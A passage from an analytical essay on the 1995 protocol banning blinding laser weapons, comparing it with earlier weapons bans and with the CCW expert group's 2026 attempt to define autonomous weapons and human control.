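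The protocol's numerical threshold for blindness has limited use because it measures only the victim's injury. A doctor can use it to decide whether a wounded soldier is blind under the treaty. An engineer can't use it to work out how powerful a laser may be, since the same beam can blind someone at one distance and do no lasting harm at a greater one. An investigator can't use it to prove a violation of Article 1 either, because even a completely blind victim may have been hit by a rangefinder, which isn't designed to blind.

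### Three devices and the same injury

The Senate committee divides the ban in Article 1 into four conditions. The device must be a weapon, it must be specifically designed for its effect, that effect must be permanent blindness, and the blindness must be to unenhanced vision. A footnote explains that the committee treats design as a separate condition because "virtually any laser" can injure the eye or even blind someone in the right circumstances. Whether a laser injures or only dazzles depends partly on the target's distance. *Laser Safety* describes how safety engineers calculate one distance for the hazard of eye damage and another for dazzle, which is reversible.

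The protocol bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, but not lasers that cause it incidentally in legitimate military use. Suppose three soldiers are hit by different lasers and each is left with 20/400 vision in both eyes, which counts as permanent blindness under Article 4. The first was looking towards a tank whose crew was using a laser rangefinder, and the second was standing near a camera that the enemy was trying to disable with an anti-sensor laser. The third was the target of a rifle laser built to blind people, and only that laser is banned.

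| Device | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangefinder | Permitted, because its function is to measure distance | The army must take feasible precautions, such as training | Excuses accidental blinding |
| Anti-sensor laser | Permitted, unless its designers also meant it to blind people | The same duty, but harder to fulfil because the beam is more dangerous | Excuses the blinding of someone near the sensor; disputed for someone using binoculars |
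| Rifle laser built to blind | Use and transfer banned | Precautions cannot make its use lawful | No excuse, because blinding is the purpose |

A laser made to disable sensors and a laser rifle made to blind people could be almost the same device. Doswald-Beck estimated that anti-sensor battlefield lasers were likely to permanently blind people at several hundred metres or even a kilometre, and people looking through optics at several kilometres. To tell the two weapons apart, an investigator would need evidence of what the designers intended, such as the army's specifications, test reports or advertising. Norinco's leaflet for the ZM-87, the Chinese laser offered for sale in 1995, listed injury to enemy eyes as a main use, but a more careful company could have sold the same device as a camera jammer.

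The protocol thus bans lasers built to blind people but leaves every modern army with other lasers that can do so. A ban on all lasers capable of blinding would have covered rangefinders, target designators and probably many civilian lasers, and no major military would have accepted it. The ban's narrow scope appealed to the United States. When the State Department recommended ratification in 1996, it wrote that the protocol would reduce the risk of blinding lasers spreading and also clarify "the legitimacy of other types of battlefield lasers". Its letter appears in the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997).

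### What the protocol leaves out

A party may still design, test, manufacture and store blinding lasers. Opponents of a production ban had said it would need verification, and Hoffmann, the chairman in Vienna, agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive. The design test would have made them especially awkward, because inspectors who found a powerful portable laser in a factory would have had to read the company's design files to learn its purpose. Few governments would want to show foreigners the files for their other military lasers.

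But the difficulty of verification cannot fully explain why the protocol does not ban production, because the same delegates accepted a ban on transfers without any means of checking it. A foreign sale is easier to notice than production at home, since it involves a buyer, a shipment and often advertising, but the delegates could still have relied on trust for both. The opponents evidently thought an unverified production ban was worse than none, and some may have wanted to keep the option of building the weapon.

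Supporters of a production ban got the conference's report to mention the issue as one for a later review. In their final declaration, the parties also recognised the need for a "total prohibition of blinding laser weapons" and listed production, stockpiling and compliance among the subjects they might take up in future. Doswald-Beck thought none of this would be necessary if governments respected the protocol's general purpose.

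The protocol has no compliance procedure. Austria proposed a weak clause that would only have required parties to consult each other about problems of interpretation and application, but the negotiators ran out of time to discuss it. Without it, a government that suspects a violation has no procedure under the protocol for demanding an explanation. CCW parties submit national annual reports, which UNODA uses to keep a list of official contacts, but governments write these reports about themselves, so they are no substitute for inspections.

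Nobody in Vienna proposed describing the weapon in technical terms, such as its wavelength or power. The ICRC thought this would be extremely difficult and cause long delays. Because the text leaves out such terms, new kinds of laser do not make it out of date, but nobody can settle an argument about a device by measuring its beam.

The protocol is also limited in when it applies. As adopted, it covered only wars between states. In 2001 the parties amended the CCW to extend the laser protocol and the three older protocols to civil wars, and 90 states had accepted the amendment by March 2025. The amendment did not extend the protocol to peacetime. Austria had wanted it to apply "in all circumstances including armed conflict and times of peace", and seven states in Vienna preferred wording of this kind. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Additional Protocol to the Convention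 on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*) gives the statements that 17 parties attached when they joined. Fourteen of them, including Britain, Germany and Australia, undertook in one form or another to apply the protocol outside armed conflict, but China, Russia and the United States did not.

### Membership and American ratification

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth state to accept it. By March 2025 it had 111 parties. China and France joined in 1998, Britain and Russia in 1999, and the United States in 2009, so all five permanent members of the UN Security Council are bound by it. India, Pakistan and Israel are also parties. North Korea and Iran have not joined the CCW, although Iran spoke in favour of a laser ban in 1994.

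Some lawyers think the ban on use binds these countries anyway. *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) classes it as customary law in all armed conflicts, in words almost identical to the first sentence of Article 1. Customary law depends on what states do because they believe the law requires it. This is hard to show for a weapon that few armies have ever had, because most governments would not be using it even if it were legal.

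American ratification took more than 13 years, even though the protocol was based on the Pentagon's own policy. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in January 1997, saying that blinding lasers "are not needed by our military forces" and describing them as potential future weapons whose emergence the United States wanted to prevent. The Senate committee did not hold a hearing until April 2008. By then the Pentagon strongly supported ratification and told the committee that it had no "plans or desire to develop and use blinding laser weapons". The Senate approved the protocol that September as one of four measures that had been waiting for years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves Pacts Regulating Conventional Arms*. It took effect for the United States in July 2009.

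The Senate attached two conditions to its approval. The first, an "understanding" about Article 2, is that anyone who plans, authorises or carries out a military action may be judged only on the information reasonably available at the time. This addresses the same worry about liability that had shaped Article 2 in Vienna. Under the second, the protocol operates as federal law but gives private individuals no rights they can enforce in American courts, so a person blinded by an American laser could not sue under it. The committee noted that the United States already followed the protocol in practice and needed no new laws or military directives.

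### Lasers since 1995

The ZM-87, which Norinco had apparently taken off the market, was suspected in several incidents after the ban. In 1997 a Canadian pilot and an American naval intelligence officer were in a helicopter near the Russian ship *Kapitan Man*, off the coast of Washington state, when both suffered severe eye pain and temporary blindness. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* identifies a ZM-87 as the suspected cause and reports that both men apparently suffered lasting impairments. But investigators never confirmed that the ship had a laser. Even if it did, the incident could not have violated the protocol, which was not yet in force.

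In March 2003 a laser lit up two American Apache helicopters near the border between North and South Korea. UPI's *N. Korea fired laser at troops* (2003) repeats a Washington Times report in which an official said, "These are blinding laser weapons", and linked them to a Chinese laser gun. *South Korea* (2003), an account on a laser-safety website, reports that the helicopters' laser detectors went off but that neither the pilots nor the aircraft were affected. An Army spokesperson said that nobody knew whether the North Koreans were responsible, and pointed out that their forces used laser rangefinders and designators.

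North Korea is not a party, so the more serious legal question is whether China supplied the weapon. American intelligence officials reportedly thought North Korea had bought a ZM-87. A sale after May 1999, when the protocol took effect for China, would have violated the ban on transfers, but an earlier sale would have been legal. There is too little evidence to support an accusation, and the protocol has no procedure for gathering more.

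The most direct evidence that blinding lasers still exist comes from the Chinese press. In December 2015 the army newspaper PLA Daily reported that China had been "updating its home-made blinding laser weapons in recent years", according to a summary by CCAS, an Indian research centre. The newspaper said these weapons were mainly for blinding targets at short range or interfering with laser and night-vision equipment. The state-run Global Times published drawings of soldiers firing such lasers at enemy troops and named four models, two of which had "Blinding Laser Weapon" in their names.

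These reports do not prove a violation. "Blinding" can refer to a camera as well as an eye, and at least one of the four models was officially a dazzler. Even if China designed all of them to destroy eyesight, it could still own them, because the 1995 protocol bans only use and transfer, not production. China's Type 99 tank also carries a powerful laser for disabling enemy rangefinders and target designators, the kind of anti-optics weapon that Doswald-Beck had thought governments would find difficult to introduce.

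Armies have meanwhile openly used dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people only temporarily. American soldiers in Iraq shone them at vehicles approaching checkpoints to warn the drivers. The Senate committee considered this legal because the devices were not specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. That is correct under Article 1, but avoiding permanent blindness still depends on the soldier judging the distance properly as the car gets closer. Article 2 therefore matters more for dazzlers than Article 1.

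Police dazzlers fall even more clearly outside the protocol, because they too are meant to have temporary effects and ordinary policing is not armed conflict. But a party that has promised to apply the protocol in peacetime would still have to keep its police from using a laser built to blind people permanently.

Other governments have used lasers to harass ships and aircraft in peacetime. On 6 February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship shone one at the Philippine Coast Guard vessel *Malapascua*. *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook* (Friis, 2023) describes this as part of a pattern that includes lasers aimed at American and Australian military helicopters and surveillance planes. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea, which China denied. That November the British defence secretary, John Healey, said the Russian ship *Yantar* had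 directed lasers at the pilots of a British patrol aircraft. China and Russia are both parties to the protocol, but neither has agreed to apply it in peacetime. None of these incidents has produced evidence of a weapon designed to blind permanently.

Much more powerful lasers are also coming into service, mainly to shoot down drones. Janes reports that Britain awarded a £316 million contract in November 2025 to fit its warships with DragonFire, a 50-kilowatt-class laser, and that Norinco has one of similar power. Such a weapon can destroy an eye, but its designers built it to burn through equipment, so the laser protocol does not ban it. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons does not ban it either, because that protocol covers only weapons that deliver a burning substance to the target.

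### Restraint or lack of demand

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof makes the strongest claim for the ban's success. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she writes that no signatory has ever violated the treaty and that no state has ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. The PLA Daily article appeared two weeks later, but it does not contradict her because it concerned what China owned. The incidents with aircraft do not contradict her either, because they took place outside armed conflict and involved lasers of unknown or permitted types.

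The reliability of this record depends on whether anyone would notice a violation. A laser beam is silent and usually invisible, and it leaves no fragments. The victim may not know where it came from, and his injury cannot show whether the weapon was designed to blind. A few violations could easily have gone unproved, but widespread use would have left hospitals with large numbers of soldiers with the same unusual damage to their retinas. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that no army has used blinding lasers on a large scale, but much less certain that nobody has used one at all.

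Crootof argues, less flatteringly, that the ban succeeded because states gave up very little. They understood the weapon well enough to know what they were renouncing. They kept their targeting lasers, even though these sometimes blind people, and could often achieve the same military result with a dazzler. They could also still build lasers to kill people, and she calls this distinction between killing and blinding "morally bizarre". The American record mostly supports her. The Pentagon had renounced the weapon before the Vienna conference began, and it told the Senate 13 years later that it still did not want one.

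Some demand did exist, since the US Army had wanted the LCMS in quantity and Norinco thought the ZM-87 would find customers. Even if the officials who cancelled the LCMS had no use for it, they had a reason to want a treaty, because it made their own soldiers less likely to face blinding lasers. This was part of the State Department's case for ratification. A ban can therefore be useful to a country that has already decided against a weapon, by making it harder for the next government to reverse that decision and for foreign arms companies to find buyers.

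An army that had blinding lasers and a military reason to use them, but held back because of the law, would be better evidence of the protocol's strength. The LCMS does not qualify because the Pentagon cancelled it before the conference adopted the protocol. China comes closest. Its own newspapers call some of its weapons blinding lasers, and the protocol forbids it to use them against people's eyes if they were built for that purpose. But China has not fought a war since it joined the protocol in 1998.

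## Earlier bans on weapons not yet in wide use

Some older bans have faced a harder test than the laser protocol. States banned exploding bullets in 1868, and in 1899 they banned dropping bombs from balloons and firing shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Armies later found uses for all three weapons. In 1980 states also banned weapons that injure people with fragments X-rays cannot detect, though perhaps nobody has ever wanted such weapons.

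### Exploding bullets, 1868

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, for blowing up ammunition wagons. Four years later it altered the bullet to explode on soft targets too, including people. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian government did not want to use this version or let another country take advantage of it, so it proposed a ban.

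Several other European states were developing exploding bullets. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) mentions a British major, G. V. Fosbery, whose exploding bullet had helped soldiers judge distances in steep mountains since 1863. Fosbery also noted its "strong moral effect" on an enemy. So the weapon had seen some use but was not yet in general service.

Sixteen states sent delegates to St Petersburg. Prussia had asked for a wider conference, but Britain and France were reluctant to accept broad limits on new weapons. The British argued that regulation would hold back development and that it was unwise to regulate a future nobody could foresee. Some historians attribute Britain's position to its army, which was the smallest among the great powers and relied on better technology to make up for its numbers.

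The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (1868) banned only explosive and incendiary projectiles under 400 grammes. The ban applied only in wars between parties to the declaration, and it lapsed if any other state joined either side. Britain could therefore go on using exploding bullets in its colonial wars.

Armies lost little by giving up exploding bullets for use against people. An ordinary rifle bullet is enough to disable the one man it normally hits, so an explosion inside his body adds to the injury without putting anyone else out of action. But the ban also covered bullets for blowing up ammunition wagons, because the delegates had rejected a Russian proposal for a partial ban. Bullets for use against equipment had a real military purpose, and this part of the ban did not last.

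### How the 400-gramme limit aged

The smallest artillery shell in 1868 weighed 400 grammes, according to *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012). Explosive projectiles below that weight were rifle bullets, which would probably hit one person, while heavier ones were shells, which could hit a group or wreck equipment. The delegates used weight as a stand-in for this difference in effect, and it worked fairly well then.

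The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes, but armies later adopted several kinds. During the First World War they introduced exploding bullets to shoot down aircraft. They then adopted small rounds that pierce a lightly armoured vehicle and burst inside it, and soldiers have widely used 40-millimetre grenades fired from launchers since the Vietnam War. Trobec found many explosive projectiles under 400 grammes in one manufacturer's current handbook, including some for use against people. The declaration had invited the parties to reach a further understanding on new inventions once someone made a precise proposal. Instead, armies adopted the new ammunition, and Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck report that nobody objected.

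Their statement of the customary rule no longer includes the number. It forbids the use against people of bullets that explode within the human body. Here too, lawyers now disagree about whether to judge a bullet's legality by its design or its capability. According to Just Security's *British Forces Hit the Islamic State With 'the Punisher'*, the American military manual refers to bullets "specifically designed" to explode in the body, while the ICRC also rejects using bullets against people if they explode in the body without being designed to.

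The XM25, or "Punisher", is an American hand-held weapon whose 25-millimetre rounds burst in the air above soldiers hiding behind a wall. Its rounds weigh less than the 400-gramme limit in the 1868 declaration, but the declaration did not apply when British special forces reportedly used the weapon in Libya, because the fighting was not between parties to it. Just Security argues that customary law also permits the weapon, since the round explodes outside the body and can hit several people at once. Some lawyers disagree, but the argument depends on how the round works and hardly at all on its weight.

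A numerical limit is easy to check, but it becomes outdated when technology changes what the number represents. A limit on training compute would have this problem if developers learned to train equally capable AI models with less computation.

### Bombs from balloons, 1899

At the first Hague Peace Conference, states agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". Armies had used balloons on a small scale in earlier wars, and people speculated widely about military aircraft, but the aeroplane did not yet exist. Because the drafters had included similar new methods, the invention of the aeroplane did not make the wording obsolete.

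The *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* (1899) was weak because it banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons for only five years. Delegates objected to balloons partly because bombs could not be aimed accurately from them, and they expected steerable balloons to be more accurate before long. They therefore gave up the weapon only for as long as they expected it to stay inaccurate. Britain refused even this limited ban. Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* records that China ratified in November 1904, less than ten months before the declaration expired on 4 September 1905.

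By the second Hague conference, in 1907, aircraft looked much more useful. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed extending the ban. Britain now supported an extension because it feared that air power would threaten its navy's supremacy. The conference adopted a renewal, which took effect in 1909 and is formally still in force, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. But too few of the important military powers accepted it for it to matter. Italy carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in November 1911, during its war with Turkey. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

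### Asphyxiating gas, 1899

The first Hague conference also prohibited projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Nobody had developed such shells. The American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that it was therefore impossible to show that they were inhumane or unnecessarily cruel. The states that accepted the ban gave up a weapon they did not have and whose value they could not judge.

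*Challenging the Laws of War by Technology* (Vec, 2017) surveyed lawyers' commentaries on the laws of war published before the first major gas attack. Hardly any discussed gas, and most treated the separate Hague ban on poison as a rule about wells, food or poisoned weapons.

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899) covered only projectiles, and only those whose sole purpose was to spread gas. German lawyers later argued that a shell was legal if it also scattered metal fragments. German forces fired gas shells in October 1914 and January 1915, with little effect (1914-1918-online, *gas warfare*). Then, on 22 April 1915, they opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front at Ypres and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy trenches. The declaration's wording did not cover this method, because cylinders are not projectiles. When a member of the House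 of Commons asked about this the following month, the minister conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles but said its object was obviously to prevent the use of gas, however it was released (Hansard, 1915).

Better drafting would probably not have saved the ban. The cylinders were militarily attractive because they could cover a far larger area than shells. German officials relied on the declaration's wording, but they also described their attack as a reprisal for French use of gas, and Vec points out that a government has no need to plead reprisal for something it considers legal. However, Fritz Haber, the chemist who planned the attacks, maintained that the chief of the general staff had reviewed the law and found no violation. The Allies soon used gas themselves. Their weapons included phosgene shells, which the French fired near Verdun even though the declaration had been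 written specifically to prevent the use of gas shells. When the ICRC protested in February 1918, the Allies also pleaded reprisal.

The laser protocol is harder to evade than the gas declaration because it has no "sole object" loophole, but its wording would not stop a government that had decided to break the rule and claim the enemy had broken it first.

States took up the issue of gas again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* notes that negotiators had also tried to control toxic chemicals themselves, but found that the same substances had peaceful uses. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017) describes the protocol as a promise not to use gas first, with no system of verification or enforcement. By 1936 Britain was making 20 tons of mustard gas a week and planning to make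 more, so that it could retaliate. The threat of retaliation gave governments a reason to keep their promise. They had no such reason in 1915, when only one side was ready for a large gas attack.

### Fragments that X-rays cannot detect, 1980

Protocol I to the CCW bans weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. A surgeon who cannot find a fragment may be unable to remove it, yet the fragment is no better at disabling a soldier than a metal one. The ban is narrow and would not cover, for example, a bomb that kills by blast but has some plastic in its casing.

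It is doubtful that anyone was developing such a weapon. A commenter on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, wrote that the weapon had never existed, that some countries suspected the Americans of inventing it, and that the United States agreed to the ban because it was not developing it. The commenter gave no evidence, so this account of American motives may be wrong. But the protocol has more parties than any other in the CCW, as one would expect if it required governments to give up almost nothing.

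Military value explains the different outcomes of Protocol I and the balloon declaration better than drafting does. Nunn, in the Lieber Institute article on the CCW's lessons for autonomous weapons, calls Protocol I "arms control at its cleanest" and credits its early, precise wording, which engineers could understand and test against. Precision makes a rule easier to follow, but if nobody wanted the weapon, the protocol would have the same perfect compliance record however it was worded. The balloon declaration, whose wording was broad enough to cover aeroplanes, collapsed as soon as the leading military powers took an interest in bombing.

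### The case for acting early

A 2025 study in *International Affairs* is more hopeful about bans agreed before a weapon's first extensive use. It compares the bans on exploding bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers, which come from different periods and had different degrees of success. For each, the study examines how useful states thought the weapon was in battle and what moral objections people raised, then follows the rule over decades.

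According to the study, timing affects both sides of that judgement. Campaigners against a new weapon have no victims to point to, so governments can dismiss the harm as speculation, as Mahan did with gas. Campaigners therefore have to liken the weapon to something people already condemn, which is why the ICRC compared blinding lasers with the gas of 1918. They can also appeal to older rules, and every treaty adds more of these.

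Before a weapon has been tested, governments have to guess how useful it will be. This usually makes them want to keep their options open, but it can also lead a state to support a ban if it expects the weapon to work better for its rivals. Britain supported a ban on aerial bombing in 1907 for this reason, expecting its rivals to gain more from aircraft than it would.

The study's main conclusion is that an early rule can be valuable even if it fails, because later negotiators can build on it. Its best evidence is the expanding or "dum-dum" bullet, which Britain began making near Calcutta in the 1890s. The bullet flattened in the body instead of exploding, so the British government could argue that it complied with the 1868 declaration. Critics replied that it violated the declaration's spirit, and the 1899 conference banned it. British officers considered the bullet effective, and British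 commentators suspected, with some reason, that other powers wanted to take away a British advantage. Britain still accepted the ban in 1907 because it was worried about its reputation. This is an exception to the pattern of the gas and balloon rules, since Britain gave up a weapon that some of its soldiers still wanted. Dum-dum bullets were easier to give up than gas or aircraft, though, because an army could still fire ordinary bullets.

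The study is less convincing about failed bans. It says that the rule on exploding bullets has gone "mostly unchallenged", which is true of bullets that explode inside people but not of the 400-gramme limit that states agreed on. It also judges bans over such a long period that almost no early ban could count as a failure, because some later rule will usually resemble it. On bombing, it notes that the French air force felt obliged in 1915 to justify a raid on German factories by saying that the factories made poison gas. The older rules may well have created that obligation, but the French still bombed the factories. States did not formally agree on a set of rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, 78 years after the balloon declaration.

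## Autonomous weapons and the missing definition

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued a policy on autonomy in its weapons, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A year later, the CCW's parties agreed to take up the subject. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is open to every party and consists mostly of diplomats and officials. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records the group's later mandates and meetings.

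The group first met formally for five days in November 2017. Disagreement about how to define autonomy took up most of the time, according to *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, an analysis by the Danish institute DIIS. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which defined the weapon. In 2023 they asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let governments work on rules before deciding whether they would be binding.

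Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the drafting, which took 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Delegates worked from a draft he kept revising, known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 countries were ready a year later.

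On 4 September 2026, the last day of its last session, the group had not yet agreed on a report. The chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that keeps a deadline from passing, and the delegates adopted the report by consensus that night. All 128 parties accepted its description of an autonomous weapon, but the chair called the description only a "working characterization", and the report leaves later negotiators free to change it.

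### What each definition covers

The new text has at least five alternatives, and the easiest way to see how they differ is to apply each one to the same three weapons.

Once a ship's crew has switched its missile defence to automatic, a computer uses radar to find an incoming missile and fires a gun at it, because the missile could hit before a person had time to react. European Security & Defence's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2024) gives missile interception as an example of autonomy that people already accept.

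Another is the Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes how the Harpy circles, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

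The remaining weapon is a hypothetical drone that searches an area for people who fit a profile, such as anyone carrying a rifle, and shoots them without an operator's approval.

The Pentagon's definition covers all three. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that it depends on the human operator's role, not the machine's sophistication. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" with no further intervention by an operator. The ship's defence qualifies even if an officer is watching the screen and can stop it. The Pentagon can use a broad definition because its policy prohibits nothing. The policy requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons but exempts supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden missile attacks.

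The ICRC's definition gives the same results. It covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, uses a definition that also gives these results. It covers weapons that detect a target and attack it based on sensor data instead of a direct human command. The coalition also wants to drop "lethal" from the UN's term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", because lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics.

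China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 position paper, which listed five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The ship's defence has an off switch and the Harpy attacks only radars, so neither qualifies. The drone would qualify only if nobody could recall it, it shot people indiscriminately and it kept learning. China said the same year that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Under China's definition, such a ban would have constrained armies very little, because they have little use for a weapon they can neither aim nor stop.

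Russia has defined the weapon as an unmanned technical means "other than ordnance", intended to carry out combat and support missions without any involvement of an operator. This excludes the Harpy, which is ordnance because it destroys itself in the attack, and the ship's defence, which has a crew. The drone would count if it could return to base, but probably not if it killed by crashing into its victim and exploding. Oddly, an unarmed robot truck carrying supplies would also seem to meet the definition.

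The expert group's text of September 2026 uses a capability test. It describes weapons and other components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by the person operating them. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated on the record before the text was final that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. Delegates had considered proposals to use such criteria and had not adopted them. Delegates in Vienna made the opposite choice in 1995, when they banned only lasers "specifically designed" to blind.

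Under this test the drone is an autonomous weapon, and so is the Harpy, since an attack on a radar can kill the radar's crew. The Harpy qualifies even though people chose hostile radars as the type of target. The chair explained that the description excludes a weapon if its operators have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but covers it if they have picked a category and left the weapon to find members of it.

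The ship's defence is a less clear case. Missiles carry no crew, but a gun that can shoot down a missile can usually shoot down a piloted aircraft too, and on the chair's reading that capability is enough for the gun to count. An interceptor that could hit only missiles would presumably not count. A test of primary function would probably have excluded both the gun and the interceptor.

| Definition | Ship's missile defence | Harpy | Drone that picks out people |
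|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| ICRC | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Stop Killer Robots | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Expert group, September 2026 | Covered if it can also hit crewed aircraft | Covered | Covered |
| Russia | Not covered, because it has a crew | Not covered, because it is ordnance | Covered only if reusable and without an operator |
| China | Not covered, because the crew can stop it | Not covered, because it attacks only radars | Covered only if unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to learn |

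Four of the six definitions thus include weapons that armed forces already own and do not intend to give up. The Russian and Chinese definitions exclude those weapons, but they also exclude many versions of the drone, the weapon that most worries campaigners.

### Why autonomy is hard to isolate

When Sweden and the ICRC asked for a ban on blinding lasers, they could point to a particular device, but autonomy isn't limited to one kind of device. Conn et al. (2025) observe that people usually classify weapons by munition, means of delivery or purpose, and that a weapon of any kind can be autonomous. Much the same software could find targets for a missile, a gun turret or an armed boat.

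Autonomy is also a matter of degree. A weapon may navigate by itself, avoid obstacles, suggest targets or choose them, and engineers can add these functions one at a time. In setting out the aims of an expert meeting, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) described autonomy in selecting and attacking targets as increasing incrementally and looked to existing weapons for guidance on where to set limits. The United States has argued against defining the weapons by "levels" of autonomy or technical criteria, which new technology could make obsolete, as it did the 400-gramme limit on explosive bullets. It prefers to ask whether a weapon can select and engage targets by itself. This test is simpler, but some weapons have met it for decades.

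Automation in air defence goes back to the 1950s. In the American SAGE system, computers combined data from radars around the country and showed human operators which defences could reach an intruder, and the operators gave the order. The American think tank CNAS (2021) traces the development from SAGE to weapons that could carry out every step of an engagement automatically. No wholly new kind of weapon appeared during that development that diplomats could have banned before anyone had it.

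Since the autonomy is mainly software, an army can also add it after buying the weapon. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon, has an automatic target recognition mode that compares its camera images with target types it has learned before the strike. An army could buy a drone that requires an operator to approve each shot, then remove that requirement years later with a software update that changes nothing visible on the outside. Proving what a laser was for would have been difficult too, but an army that wanted a battlefield laser at least had to build one. It is unclear whether a drone that needs only an update to choose its own targets is already "capable" of doing so.

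A weapon's autonomy may lie in a network rather than in the weapon itself. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari considers a network in which one sensor detects a possible target, a computer elsewhere analyses the data and a launcher fires. The parts doing each job can change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, and thinks that states might now have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon, simply because it could supply data for an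 attack.

Yet the text leaves out some systems that raise similar worries. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI programs that recommend targets to people, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The final text also applies only to weapons that work without an operator intervening, so it would still exclude such programs. If an officer approves a list of suggested targets after glancing at each for a few seconds, the program has done most of the selecting, but the weapon is not autonomous under the text's definition.

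The drafters have also had trouble choosing the definition's verbs. They removed "identify" from the list of functions in May 2025 and restored it that December. If the definition covers only weapons that perform every function on the list, an army could exempt a weapon by giving a person a nominal part in one of those functions. Sari prefers the older pair, "select" and "engage", and would treat identification as part of selecting.

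### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners have therefore tried to specify what people must do rather than what machines must not do. They usually call for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that a person must understand how the weapon works and what it is likely to hit, have enough time to make a real decision, and be answerable for the result. They do not count merely pressing a button when a light comes on as meaningful control.

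The expert group avoided the word "meaningful". ThePrint reported that the group's March 2026 draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", and the adopted elements also require control and human judgement. Governments understand these words very differently. Russia accepts human control in principle but thinks each state should decide what form it takes. Türkiye put on record that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control over a weapon.

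The Harpy shows why the details are contentious. Under the law of war, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objects they attack are military. Before launch, people can decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, compile the library of signals and set how close a match must be. But nobody has yet found the particular radar that the Harpy will destroy. The weapon selects it after launch, when it gathers the information and assesses the match.

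The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. At that moment the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, which is realistic only with tight limits on the types of target, the area and the duration. In a Lieber Institute article, Sari objects that nobody can verify a target the weapon has yet to find. He argues that if a person had to make every legal determination before activation, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, yet the ICRC itself does not want to ban all such weapons.

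Sari is right that some of the checking has to happen inside the machine, but this makes the limits more important. An officer who sends a radar-hunting munition over an uninhabited island for twenty minutes can foresee what it will hit far better than one who sends it over a city for several hours. Sari accepts that an army should delegate a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it. He advises the negotiators to leave "human judgment and control" undefined if they cannot agree on the details, because a poor definition would be worse than none. That may be sensible drafting, but it would leave each government to decide whether its own weapons comply.

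### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

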